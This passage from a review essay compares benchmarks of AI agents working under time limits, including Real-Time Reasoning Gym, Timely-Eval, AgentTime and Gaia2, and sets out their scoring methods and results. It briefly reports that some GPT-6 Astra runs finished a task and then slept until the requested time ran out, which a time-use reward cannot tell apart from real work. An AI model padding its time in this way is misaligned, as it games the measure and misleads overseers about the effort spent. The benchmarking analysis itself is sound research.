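| Overcooked | Planning | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Overcooked | AgileThinker | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

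The reactive agent's scores don't change because it always answers within 4,000 tokens. The planning agent's scores drop sharply when the limit falls from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens in Freeway and Overcooked, and at a slightly higher limit in Snake. R1 reasons just as well at the lower limit, but its plans arrive too late.

One game of Snake illustrates both kinds of failure. At the third step, the reactive agent heads for the nearest food, which leads it into a trap, and it crashes three steps later. The planning agent is still reasoning about the board from the first step. It correctly works out that eating the nearest food would end in a collision, but its plan doesn't account for the snake's moves since then and drives the snake into a wall. In AgileThinker, V3 uses the warning about the trap and the snake's current position to turn towards safer food.

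AgileThinker doesn't always score highest. In Snake at medium difficulty, the planning agent beats it when there is plenty of time, and the reactive agent beats it when there is very little. Wen and colleagues also tested a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, at the hard level. At 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent averaged about 0.42 over the three games and AgileThinker 0.39. Running both threads seems to help most when the slow model has time to reach something useful but not to finish.

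A program can sometimes replace the model's planning. In another version of the planning agent, R1 wrote code that chose each move from the current board. In Freeway, the code could search through the possible crossings. It scored 0.53 at the hard level, slightly more than AgileThinker's 0.51. The same approach scored 0.06 in hard Snake, where the code typically looked a few moves ahead.

AgileThinker also uses more computing power than the reactive and planning agents, because two models generate text at the same time. To check whether this explained its advantage, Wen and colleagues made the two threads take turns and together produce no more tokens than a single agent. AgileThinker then scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 when both threads ran at once. All three scores were still well above those of the reactive and planning agents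 at the same limit, so most of the gain comes from combining the two kinds of reasoning.

### Six minutes per move

To convert tokens into seconds, Wen and colleagues timed their runs through DeepSeek's own service. Each token took 0.0473 seconds, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasts about 6.3 minutes. Steps in the gym range from about three to 25 minutes. A full game of 100 steps at 8,000 tokens each would take ten and a half hours.

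"Real time" here means that the game doesn't wait for the agent, not that it runs at a speed a person would recognize. A good score in the gym shows that an agent can use several minutes well, which is closer to the pace of booking a flight than to that of avoiding a car. By contrast, *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Snake in which the snake moves one and a half times per second.

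The conversion from tokens to seconds also depends on the model and the servers. At 0.0473 seconds per token, DeepSeek produced about 21 tokens per second. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let one simulated second pass for every 64 tokens, a rate they consider broadly realistic for current models. At that rate, the gym's 8,000-token step would last about two minutes.

Wen and colleagues found that token count accounted for nearly all the variation in running time (*R*² = 0.9986, where 1 is a perfect fit). But they fitted total running time against total tokens. Slow and fast replies average out over a long run, so the fit can't show whether a particular move would have arrived in time.

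They therefore repeated the test with a real clock, giving the agents six minutes per step:

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker also comes first in each game when time is measured in seconds, as it does at 8,000 tokens per step, but scores can depend on which measure is used. With DeepSeek V3.2 at the hard level, AgileThinker scored 0.35 in Snake at 8,000 tokens per step and 0.60 at 350 seconds per step. The results support the ranking of the three designs better than they support the exact scores.

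### Comparing designs and comparing models

Wen and colleagues warn that the gym is for comparing agent designs that use the same model or model family. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so 8,000 tokens may hold more reasoning for one than for another. A small model may also generate its 8,000 tokens much faster than a large one, yet both take the same amount of game time.

Almost all of the evidence for AgileThinker comes from DeepSeek models, because the fast thread has to read the slow thread's reasoning, which other large providers hide. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wen and colleagues could pass only the slow thread's finished answer to the fast thread. In medium Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, this limited version scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the reactive agent and 0.05 for the planning agent. At 32,000 tokens per step, it had no advantage over the planning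 agent.

Tang and colleagues do compare different models by tokens. They built 50 web and game tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes, and ran six models under three clocks. One clock follows the model's actual response time, another counts tokens, and the third stops while the model thinks. The choice of clock mattered a lot. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 70 percent of the tasks when the clock stopped during thinking, 30 percent when tokens counted as time, and 14 percent in actual time.

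The order of the models changed too. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI designed for fast conversation, ranked third of the six in actual time but fifth by tokens, because its speed made up for weaker decisions. Actual time is the better measure of what users will experience today, since they benefit from that speed. A token clock is better for comparing how well models use a given amount of reasoning. However, Tang and colleagues couldn't apply it to two models that choose from a list of actions, because these don't report how many tokens they generate.

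In Gaia2, longer reasoning made GPT-5 miss its deadlines. In Tang and colleagues' tests, where tokens counted as time, the effect of more reasoning varied by model. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 percent but raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36 percent.

The gym has no setting that pauses the game while the agent thinks. Such a setting measures how well an agent decides when time doesn't matter, and Pan and colleagues include one in their benchmark of six games. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six and averaged about 44 points out of 100, compared with 28 for Jev. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points and Jev averaged 13.5.

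Pan and colleagues then had the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, write short instructions for Jev between games, after studying Jev's failures and trying out alternatives in paused games. After two rounds of this, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2 points, and it never had to wait for the slow model during play. AgileThinker needs both models throughout the game, but its slow thread can reason about the agent's current situation, whereas Jev's instructions are written before the game starts.

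### Learning when to stop thinking

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this problem well before the gym. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, from the Quebec research institute Mila, gives the example of robot chefs whose omelette burns if they act too slowly. According to *Finding the Time to Think*, most such work treats the delay as imposed by the system. That paper instead trains a small program to choose the delay. The agent either reacts at once or has a fast policy make the next few moves while a slower search prepares a better move.

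In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They train a single model to decide for itself when to keep reasoning and when to act, whereas AgileThinker divides each step between its two threads in proportions its designers fix in advance.

There are two games, each with three training tasks and a fourth task that the model meets only in the final test. In Frogger, the basic training task is to cross a small board while cars slide along the rows. Another adds three checkpoints that the agent must visit in order, and the third turns the board on its side. The unseen task is to reach the far side and return. In Snake, the training tasks are to eat five pieces of food, to eat boulders while avoiding apples, and to collect only the safe items from a labelled set. The unseen task is to eat five numbered items in ascending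 order.

The time limits are much tighter than in the gym. The game updates every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens, while the gym's shortest step is 4,000 tokens. Fifty tokens is enough for a sentence or two of reasoning.

The training has three parts. First, the model practises in games that keep running, so it experiences the cost of thinking too long.

Second, Schneider and colleagues add each new game state to the model's input as soon as it occurs, even while the model is reasoning. An agent normally receives a new observation only after it has acted. Here, a model that is planning to move up can see a car arrive in the row above and change its plan before it answers. In AgileThinker, only the fast thread receives these updates, while the slow thread keeps reasoning about the old state.

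Third, the games begin slowly and speed up during training. The time limit Δ at training step *n* is

Δ*ₙ* = Δ_start × *ρ*^⌊*n*/*κ*⌋, with *ρ* = (Δ_end / Δ_start)^(*κ*/*N*),

where *N* is the total number of training steps and *κ* is the number of steps between reductions. Schneider and colleagues start at 1,600 tokens, train for 640 steps and lower the limit every 40. If the final limit is 50 tokens, *ρ* is about 0.805, so each reduction shortens the limit by roughly a fifth. Halfway through training, the model has about 283 tokens per update.

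They start from Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, and train it with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model plays each version of a game eight times and learns from the attempts that did better than the others. For comparison, they train the same model in three other ways:

- The "synchronous" model practises in games that wait for it.
- The "S1" model has to answer before every update because the program cuts off its reasoning at the limit, a method called budget forcing.
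- The "reactive" model gives only actions, without any reasoning.

They also build a version of AgileThinker from the synchronous model.

At 400 tokens per update, the new method and S1 earned about the same reward. At 50 tokens, the new method lost 18 percent of its reward on the training tasks and 31 percent on the unseen ones, while S1 lost 43 and 54 percent, AgileThinker 60 and 52 percent, and the synchronous model at least 97 percent. Averaged over all the time limits, the new method earned 83 percent of the possible reward on the unseen tasks, S1 61 percent, and AgileThinker and the synchronous model 18 percent each.

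To find out why the methods differ, Schneider and colleagues sorted the failures into logic errors and real-time errors. In a logic error, the agent makes a bad move, such as stepping in front of a car it could see. In a real-time error, it fails because the game changed while it was still thinking. The table gives percentages of attempts at the Frogger round trip.

| Training | Won at 400 tokens | Won at 50 tokens | Logic errors at 50 | Real-time errors at 50 |
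|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| S1 | 97.2 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| New method | 94.6 | 69.3 | 11.7 | 19.0 |

The synchronous model is still reasoning when a car hits it. S1 always answers in time but often badly. The new method sometimes answers too late and sometimes answers badly, but it makes far fewer errors overall, which suggests that it has learned to think longer when that is safe. S1 does slightly better than the new method when there is plenty of time.

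Schneider and colleagues also added the parts of the training one by one in Snake. At 50 tokens on the training tasks, the synchronous model scored 0.02. Practice in games that keep running while the model thinks raised this to 0.55, adding the new observations raised it to 0.60, and starting slowly raised it to 0.85. On the unseen task, the practice raised the score from 0.01 to 0.52, and the other two changes raised it only to 0.60. Under severe time pressure, most of the improvement that carries over to a new task therefore comes from practising in running games.

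When Wen and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning at 4,000 tokens in the gym, its average score was 0.01, against 0.39 for V3. They concluded that controlling the length of the reasoning was not enough and that real-time games call for two models. But S1 uses the same kind of cut-off, and after training with it, a much smaller model became the strongest competitor to the new method. R1 may have failed more because it hadn't been trained to answer early than because the games require a second model, although the two studies differ in their models, tasks and time limits.

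AgileThinker's poor result here is weaker evidence against running two threads because Schneider and colleagues built their version from a model trained only in games that pause until the agent acts. Their version also had at most 400 tokens per update, while in the gym the fast thread alone worked best with 2,000 or more. A fairer test would train both threads in games that keep running while the agent thinks, and give the threads enough time to use each other's work.

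The new method has so far been tested in only one set of trials, with a single small model in two-dimensional games, and Schneider and colleagues measured time only in tokens. Starting slowly also requires control over the environment's speed, which a designer has over the cars in Frogger but not over traffic on a real road.

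## What does Timely Machine measure when only the clock moves?

Slow thinking is a disadvantage in Gaia2 and Real-Time Reasoning Gym because the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. In Timely-Eval, the agent works on a text game, a dataset or an exam question that stays the same until the agent acts, and only the remaining time changes.

Timely Machine is Ma and colleagues' proposal to measure a model's budget in real time rather than in tokens or tool calls. Timely-Eval is the benchmark they built on that idea, and Timely-RL is a method for training a model to work within a time limit. They used Timely-RL to turn Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, into TimelyLM-8B.

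### Generation time and tool time

Without tools, a token limit works as a time limit, as in Real-Time Reasoning Gym. With tools, a short piece of reasoning that calls a slow tool can take longer than a long one that calls a fast tool. Ma and colleagues therefore add up both kinds of time over the *N* rounds of a run:

*t*_all = Σ *t*_gen(*i*) + Σ *t*_tool(*i*), for *i* = 1 to *N*,

where *t*_gen(*i*) is the time the model spends generating text in round *i* and *t*_tool(*i*) is the time its tool call takes.

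When tools take up nearly all the time, as in the earlier example of slow fare searches, the number of rounds is roughly the time budget divided by the tool's delay. When the model's generation takes up nearly all the time, the token count is again a good measure.

In between, the benefit of thinking faster depends on the ratio *m* = *t*_tool / *t*_gen, since a round lasts (1 + *m*) × *t*_gen. Suppose a model takes 10 seconds to write each call. If the tool takes 1 second, halving the writing time shortens the round from 11 seconds to 6. If the tool takes 40 seconds, the round only shrinks from 50 seconds to 45. The ratio can change from one call to the next, and the agent doesn't know it in advance, so it has to track elapsed time and adjust.

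Slow tools are common in practice. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tool calls took 54 to 73 percent of the running time for every model tested, so the time budget mostly limited how much code an agent could run.

### Games, datasets and exam questions

Timely-Eval has three families of tasks. The first is text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player types a command like "open mailbox" and reads what happens. Ma and colleagues adapted 57 of these games and report scores for four: *Zork*, *Advent*, *Enchanter* and *Detective*. Because the games respond almost instantly, they can add any delay to each tool call.

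In the machine-learning tasks, the agent writes a program that trains a classifier, for example to identify 99 plant species from measurements of their leaves. The tool runs the program and returns the classifier's accuracy and the time the program took. A complex program may still be training when the time runs out. In one run with a limit of 5.32 seconds, TimelyLM-8B chose a random forest, a standard method that trains quickly. It finished after 5.22 seconds with 93.9 percent accuracy.

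The reasoning questions come from AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a set of generally easier mathematics problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For these questions, the only tool is a timer that returns the elapsed time, and an answer after the deadline counts as wrong.

None of these tasks changes on its own. The mailbox in *Zork* stays shut until the agent opens it, and the leaf measurements stay the same throughout the run. An agent that pauses for twenty seconds loses that time, but everything it has read is still true. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the environment is semidynamic, like chess with a clock.

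### Budgets based on each model's own speed

Timely Machine bases each model's time budgets on how long that model takes. For each reasoning question, it times the model answering once without a limit, then sets budgets of 0.75, 1, 2 and 3 times that duration. For the games, it measures the model's average time per step and allows enough time for 30, 50, 100 or 200 steps. For the machine-learning tasks, the budgets range from one to five times the average length of a round.

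Scaling the time budget to each model's speed greatly reduces the effect of raw speed on the scores. Suppose one model needs two seconds per step in *Zork* and another needs ten. A 100-step budget gives the fast model 200 seconds and the slow one 1,000, so both can make about 100 moves, and the scores mainly reflect the quality of those moves. A user who has only 200 seconds couldn't tell from the scores which model to choose.

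The budgets for reasoning questions also depend on how long a model's answers normally are. At the 0.75 budget, a model that normally spends 60 seconds on a question, much of it on repeated checks, can probably drop a few checks and finish in 45. A model that normally answers in eight seconds has to finish in six and may have nothing to cut. A low on-time rate can therefore come from a model that was already fast and concise. GPT-5.1, which doesn't reason at length on these questions, finished only 34 percent of the MATH problems on time at this budget.

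The alternative is to give every agent the same time limits, as *TML-Bench* (2026) does with 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for a data-science task. Scores then reflect what a user would get by a deadline, but they depend partly on the servers, as in Gaia2. One remedy is to publish the rate of missed deadlines together with the hardware used, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends.

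### When a smaller model beats a larger one

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues compared models under the same limits in seconds and on the same hardware. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same examples and had them play the four games with delays of zero and about 2, 10 and 50 seconds per tool call.

With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play *Detective*, the 8B model scored highest, ahead of the 14B and 32B models. In the other three games, the 32B model had no clear advantage at those time limits. With a delay of about 50 seconds, the 32B model did best in all four games.

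A made-up example shows why the order changes. Suppose the small model needs one second per move and the large one needs three. With no delay, the small model makes 120 moves in 120 seconds and the large one makes 40. With a 50-second delay per move and a budget of 1,000 seconds, the small model makes 19 moves and the large one makes 18, so the small model has almost no extra moves to make up for its weaker play.

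Speed helps a model only if it plays well enough to use the extra moves. The three smallest models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, scored below the larger ones at every delay. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) had already described this trade-off between speed and quality in tasks such as financial trading.

The experiment is useful for choosing a model, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can manage its time. Two models that ignored the clock could produce the same reversal if one were faster and the other played better.

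### Finishing on time and being right

The reasoning questions are a more direct test, because a model has to shorten its usual reasoning to meet the 0.75 budget. The table gives the percentage of questions each model finished on time and the percentage it answered correctly within the limit.

| Model | AIME: on time | AIME: correct | GPQA: on time | GPQA: correct | MATH: on time | MATH: correct |
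|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 33.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 46.0 | 42.0 |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53.3 | 33.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If so, TimelyLM-8B finished 16 on time and Qwen3-8B finished 9, but TimelyLM-8B got only two more right, 10 compared with 8. DeepSeek V3.2 also got 10 right, and every answer it finished on time was correct.

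On MATH, TimelyLM-8B was right on nearly every question it finished in time. Ma and colleagues conclude that on easier problems, finishing in time matters more than reasoning further, while on hard problems, finishing in time helps little by itself. The GPQA Diamond results fit this conclusion less well. Training raised both TimelyLM-8B's accuracy and its on-time rate there by 16 points, yet GPT-5.1 finished fewer questions on time than TimelyLM-8B and got more of them right.

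Checking the timer did not ensure that a model finished on time. DeepSeek V3.2 checked it on every question and still ran over the limit on two thirds of the AIME questions. GPT-5.1 checked it on only 8 percent of the MATH and GPQA questions and otherwise relied on short answers. When given more time, TimelyLM-8B reasoned for longer, whereas the ordinary Qwen3 models reasoned for about as long as before.

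TimelyLM-8B's results on the other tasks may come largely from practice on the tasks themselves, although they look more impressive than its results on the reasoning questions. Averaged over the budgets, it scored 27.5 points in *Zork*, compared with 2.3 for Qwen3-8B, and it beat every other model, including GPT-5.1, on all four machine-learning tasks. However, the 16 training games include all four test games, and the training reward for machine learning seems to have been accuracy on the test sets of the same four tasks. The reasoning questions are therefore better evidence that the model learned to manage time.

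### A reward for using the time allowed

Ma and colleagues first used supervised learning, training the model to imitate about a million solutions that a larger model had written under time limits, along with recorded play from the first 50 steps of the games. They then used reinforcement learning. To keep the model from relying on the speed of one machine, they multiplied the timer's readings by varying factors and added random noise.

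In Timely-RL, the reward *R* depends on both the answer and the time *t* the model took, relative to the limit *T*_max:

- *R* = 0 if the model is late.
- *R* = *r*_f if it is on time but wrong.
- *R* = *r*_f + *r* + *λU*(*t*) if it is on time and right, where *U*(*t*) = sin(π/2 × *t*/*T*_max).

For reasoning questions, *r*_f is 0.1, *r* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.4. A correct answer then earns the following rewards:

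| Share of the budget used | Time-use term *U* | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.753 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.883 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Over 100% | none | 0 |

The time-use term encourages the model to use the time allowed rather than answer quickly, because a correct answer earns more at the deadline than halfway through. The sine curve flattens near the end, so going from 90 to 100 percent of the budget adds only 0.005 to the reward, while overrunning loses all of it. The best strategy is therefore to stop a little before the deadline. If the model already has the right answer at 90 percent, continuing to the limit is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of being late by less than about half a percentage point.

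This makes sense when more time tends to produce a better result. Larger budgets raised scores in the games but made little difference in the machine-learning tasks, because the first few programs usually determined the outcome there. A user who wants a plane ticket gains nothing if the agent spends another minute after finding the right flight.

In one example, TimelyLM-8B had 5.31 seconds to work out the height of a cylinder. It checked the timer twice and answered correctly after 1.36 seconds. Under the reward formula, that answer earns about 0.76, whereas the same answer at 4.8 seconds would have earned more than 0.99. The trained model doesn't always prolong its work, even though doing so can raise its reward. The training method in *Engagement Process* (2026) avoids that incentive by rewarding any correct answer within a token budget, without a bonus for using more of it.

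Supervised learning produced most of the improvement in punctuality. On AIME at the 0.75 budget, it raised the on-time rate from 30.0 to 46.7 percent, and Timely-RL then raised it to 53.3 percent, a further gain of about two questions. On MATH, supervised learning accounted for the whole gain. When Ma and colleagues replaced Timely-RL with ordinary reinforcement learning without time limits, the AIME rate fell back to 33.3 percent. Timely-RL may therefore help mainly by preserving what the model had learned from the supervised examples.

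### Can models tell how much time has passed?

Ma and colleagues argue that language models should be intrinsically aware of time. However, TimelyLM-8B depends on a timer, and other research suggests that models judge time poorly without one.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would take on 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, while two small open models typically guessed too low. The models also compared pairs of tasks chosen so that the harder-looking one was quicker. GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs, which suggests it was judging by apparent difficulty.

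Asking models afterwards how long they had taken didn't help much. GPT-4o estimated an average of 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and in a test with tools it reported 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) presents evidence that models can associate the length of a text with the time it takes. But a model would also need information about its own speed. As Garikaparthi points out, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the model can't detect which machine it is running on.

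Poor time awareness can also make a competent strategy fail. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The agents reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32 percent when each message came with the time remaining. When the limit was on the number of turns instead, almost every negotiation ended in a deal, so the agents could bargain well enough.

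Stating the remaining time may have helped partly because it conveyed urgency. In follow-up tests by Sehgal and colleagues, urgent wording sometimes worked better than a countdown in seconds.

Timely-Eval doesn't require agents to judge whether information is out of date, because nothing they read there goes out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, which measures whether agents look something up again when enough time has passed for it to have changed. For example, an agent should recheck a share price after a few minutes but doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent for agreement with human judgments, where guessing scores 50.

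Newer models can be much better at keeping to a requested time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents with access to a clock to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable 5.1 typically worked only about twice as long, while Astra worked 12 times as long.

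But an agent can finish at the right time without using the time well. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent seemed to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. A reward for time use such as Timely-RL's can't distinguish sleeping from useful work. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent also scored the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

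All three agents still tended to overestimate how long they would need. They could report fairly accurately how long a finished run had taken, but only when the transcript contained timestamps and other clues. Without these, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. The agents seem to infer elapsed time from the record of the run, much as TimelyLM-8B reads it from a timer.

An agent on a budget must also judge whether it can still finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs and asked the same models at each step how much more they would need to spend, mostly in tokens, or whether success had become impossible. Here the models tended to underestimate how much more they would need. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the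 model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

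## Do these three suites show whether an agent can abandon and rebuild a plan?

In May 2026, Hui and colleagues argued that suites such as Gaia2, Real-Time Reasoning Gym and Timely-Eval measure how quickly a model responds to change, "treating responsiveness as the primary indicator of competence". They say these suites largely don't test whether an agent can abandon a failed plan and build a new one with several steps. They built a benchmark, STT-Arena, to test that ability.

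They also object that changes in the older suites are "gradual or predictable", like deadlines and streams of new data, whereas a real disruption can come abruptly at any step. They add that these suites don't require agents to replan after unexpected disruptions that involve both time and location. That requirement is narrower than it needs to be. A cancelled flight breaks a plan whether or not location is involved, so a suite could test replanning well without any spatial element.

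The claim about responsiveness is overstated, because all three suites require an agent to act correctly as well as promptly. Time is one of Gaia2's seven equally weighted splits, and GPT-5 (high) came first overall despite failing every Time scenario. In the gym, the reactive agent always answered in time but averaged only 0.15 at the hard level. On Timely-Eval's reasoning questions, a wrong answer counts as wrong even if it arrives on time.

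However, a suite could reward correct and timely action without ever invalidating an agent's plan. Whether these three test replanning depends on what goes wrong in their tasks and how an agent has to respond.

### Gaia2: a change the user has announced

Gaia2 fits the critics' argument least well because its Adaptability split is devoted to tasks in which an event requires the agent to revise what it has done. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) compare their own benchmark with seven others by what each checks after an interruption. Of the seven, they credit only Gaia2 with explicit checks on both updating the plan and fixing the affected work.

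An agent that passes one of these scenarios has changed course. In the property-viewing scenario, it has to switch to the listing Kaida names in her reply, and it can't know beforehand which one she will name. Annotators also add distractor events that resemble the important one, so the agent has to work out which one matters.

But the user has already told the agent that Kaida may suggest a change and what to do if she does. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the old plan still stands, or whether the user would accept a different one. By contrast, a user who asks for a direct flight to Oslo rarely adds instructions for what to do if the airline cancels it.

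The harness also makes the change easier to notice by notifying the agent of Kaida's reply. The problem is easy to diagnose too, because Kaida explains what has changed, whereas an agent that sees only "booking failed" has to find out why.

A low score on the split is hard to interpret because the next turn normally starts only if the first was correct. An agent's success rate is therefore the product of how often it gets the first arrangement right and how often it then adapts. An agent that gets the first arrangement right 80 percent of the time and adapts in half of those cases scores 40 percent. An agent that gets the first arrangement right only half the time but adapts in 80 percent of those cases also scores 40 percent, although it is much better at adapting.

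Froger and colleagues' results suggest that the first part matters a lot. Across the 14 model configurations they tested, Adaptability and Execution scores have a correlation of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Execution scenarios test long series of actions that don't require a change of plan. A high correlation is expected because stronger models tend to do better at most things, but one this high leaves little room for a separate skill at adapting to affect the ranking.

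Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring an agent's response to an event separately from its success at the whole task. In their benchmark, a main agent hands parts of a task to other agents and keeps working while their results come in. Some results overturn earlier work, and others are outdated or duplicates that the agent should ignore. Of the nine models tested, Qwen3.7 Plus ranked third for its responses but seventh for task success, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked sixth for its responses and third for task success. One flaw in the response score is that an agent gets zero both when it handles a result badly and when it ends its run before the result arrives.

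Two other Gaia2 splits test parts of recovery. In the Noise split, tool calls fail at random one time in ten, so the agent can usually repeat the call and keep its plan. In the Ambiguity split, some requests are impossible, such as an order for an out-of-stock item, and the agent should say so. The obstacle exists from the start, so the agent has no working plan to abandon.

Hui and colleagues' criticism is therefore only partly right about Gaia2. The suite tests whether an agent can carry out a revision that the user has foreseen, but it provides little evidence about how agents handle changes that nobody has mentioned.

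### When the verifier fails a repair

Gaia2's verifier counts state-changing tool calls, so an agent that makes a mistake and then repairs it fails. The rule also affects an agent that adapts in its own way, for example by sending Kaida one more message to confirm the new time. It doesn't affect the change of appointment after Kaida's reply, because the annotators' solution includes it.

Meta's researchers say the rule of checking every action gives them more control than checking only the final state, for example when safety depends on an agent being right the first time. *ARE* adds that people find a sequence of actions easier to read and annotate than a list of differences between two states of the phone. Froger and colleagues also argue that checking each action makes it easier to assign credit to particular actions when training a model on the verifier's verdicts.

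These are good reasons in a test of careful assistants. But Gaia2 can't measure how often agents recover from their own mistakes, because it gives a run zero whether or not the agent repairs the mistake.

Zeng and colleagues' scoring method can distinguish a clean run from a repaired one without this drawback. For each event, they write a contract with up to four requirements for the process: make the necessary changes, preserve valid work, avoid prohibited changes and carry out the required checks. The process score averages the results for the requirements that apply. A separate outcome score reflects the final state, and the total is the average of the two. A later repair can raise the outcome score, but the process score still reflects any prohibited side effect.

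Suppose an agent books a viewing on the wrong day, sending out a false invitation, and then corrects the booking and checks it. If all four requirements apply and the agent violates only the one on prohibited changes, its process score is 0.75 and its outcome score is 1. The total is 100 × (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 87.5. An agent that leaves the mistake in place scores much lower, and one that never makes it scores 100. Under Gaia2's rule, the agent that corrects the mistake and the one that leaves it in place get the same score.

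The drawback is that somebody has to write a contract for every event, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts may leave out some valid responses. But they adapted 40 of their 200 tasks from Gaia2, so its scenarios can support this kind of scoring.

### Outdated plans in the games

Real-Time Reasoning Gym tests whether an agent can abandon a plan, since agents in it fail because they keep following old ones. The planning agent, for example, steered the snake into a wall by following an old plan.

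However, the agent rarely has to find out why the plan failed. In Freeway, Wen and colleagues give the agent the exact rules of movement. If a right-moving car has speed *s* and its front is at position *h* on turn *t*, the front will be at *h* + *s*(*T* − *t*) on turn *T*. The agent can calculate where every car already on the road will be, although new cars may appear. This fits Hui and colleagues' description of predictable change.

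The goal, the rules and the available moves also stay the same throughout each game. When a plan goes out of date, the agent can nearly always recover by looking at the current board and planning again from there. It never has to investigate why a move has stopped working, and no new restriction makes the goal impossible.

Overcooked comes closest to requiring a diagnosis, since Wen and colleagues note that good play may involve inferring a partner's intentions from its past actions. But the scripted cook has only two policies, so the agent has little to infer.

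After a collision, an agent can try again in Freeway but not in Snake. Both games' scores measure only the result of the whole game, so they don't separate the quality of the new plan from the quality of the first one.

### Timely-Eval: a plan that takes too long

Hui and colleagues are right about Timely-Eval. Ma and colleagues vary the time budget and the tool delay, and neither change makes a correct method incorrect. For example, a proof that works with three minutes left still works with one minute left, if the model can finish it in time.

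An agent may still have to give up an approach because it is too slow or fails. The instructions for the reasoning questions tell the model to "decisively pivot" to a quicker method if its current one is taking too long. In the machine-learning tasks, an agent whose program crashes or runs for too long has to write another. The agent does change its plan in these cases, but it does so because of limited time or its own mistake, while the data and the goal stay the same.

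A player in a text adventure may also find a route unexpectedly blocked and have to look for another. But the game score doesn't show how well an agent handled that obstacle, because it also depends on how many moves the agent had time for and how well it explored elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues designed the suite to test whether models adjust to a time limit, so the lack of replanning is not a design fault. Because of that omission, though, a high score does not show that an agent can cope with every kind of change.

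### Does a fast agent also adapt well?

If the same models did well at both responding in time and changing their plans, a test of one skill would also be a rough test of the other. We can compare the two skills in Gaia2 because Froger and colleagues ran the same models on the splits for both.

GPT-5 (high) scored 0.0 percent on Time and 40.4 percent on Adaptability. GPT-4o scored higher on Time, at 5.8 percent, but only 6.2 percent on Adaptability. Claude 4 Sonnet was among the best on both, so a model can be both fast and adaptable. Across the 14 configurations, the correlation between Time and Adaptability scores is 0.44, far below the 0.98 between Adaptability and Execution. A developer who chose a model by its Time score could easily end up with one that adapts badly.

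In instant mode, where thinking takes almost no simulated time, GPT-5 (high) scored 34.4 percent on Time, not far below its Adaptability score. The same model might therefore do fairly well on both splits if it ran on much faster servers, so this comparison doesn't show that the two splits require different kinds of reasoning.

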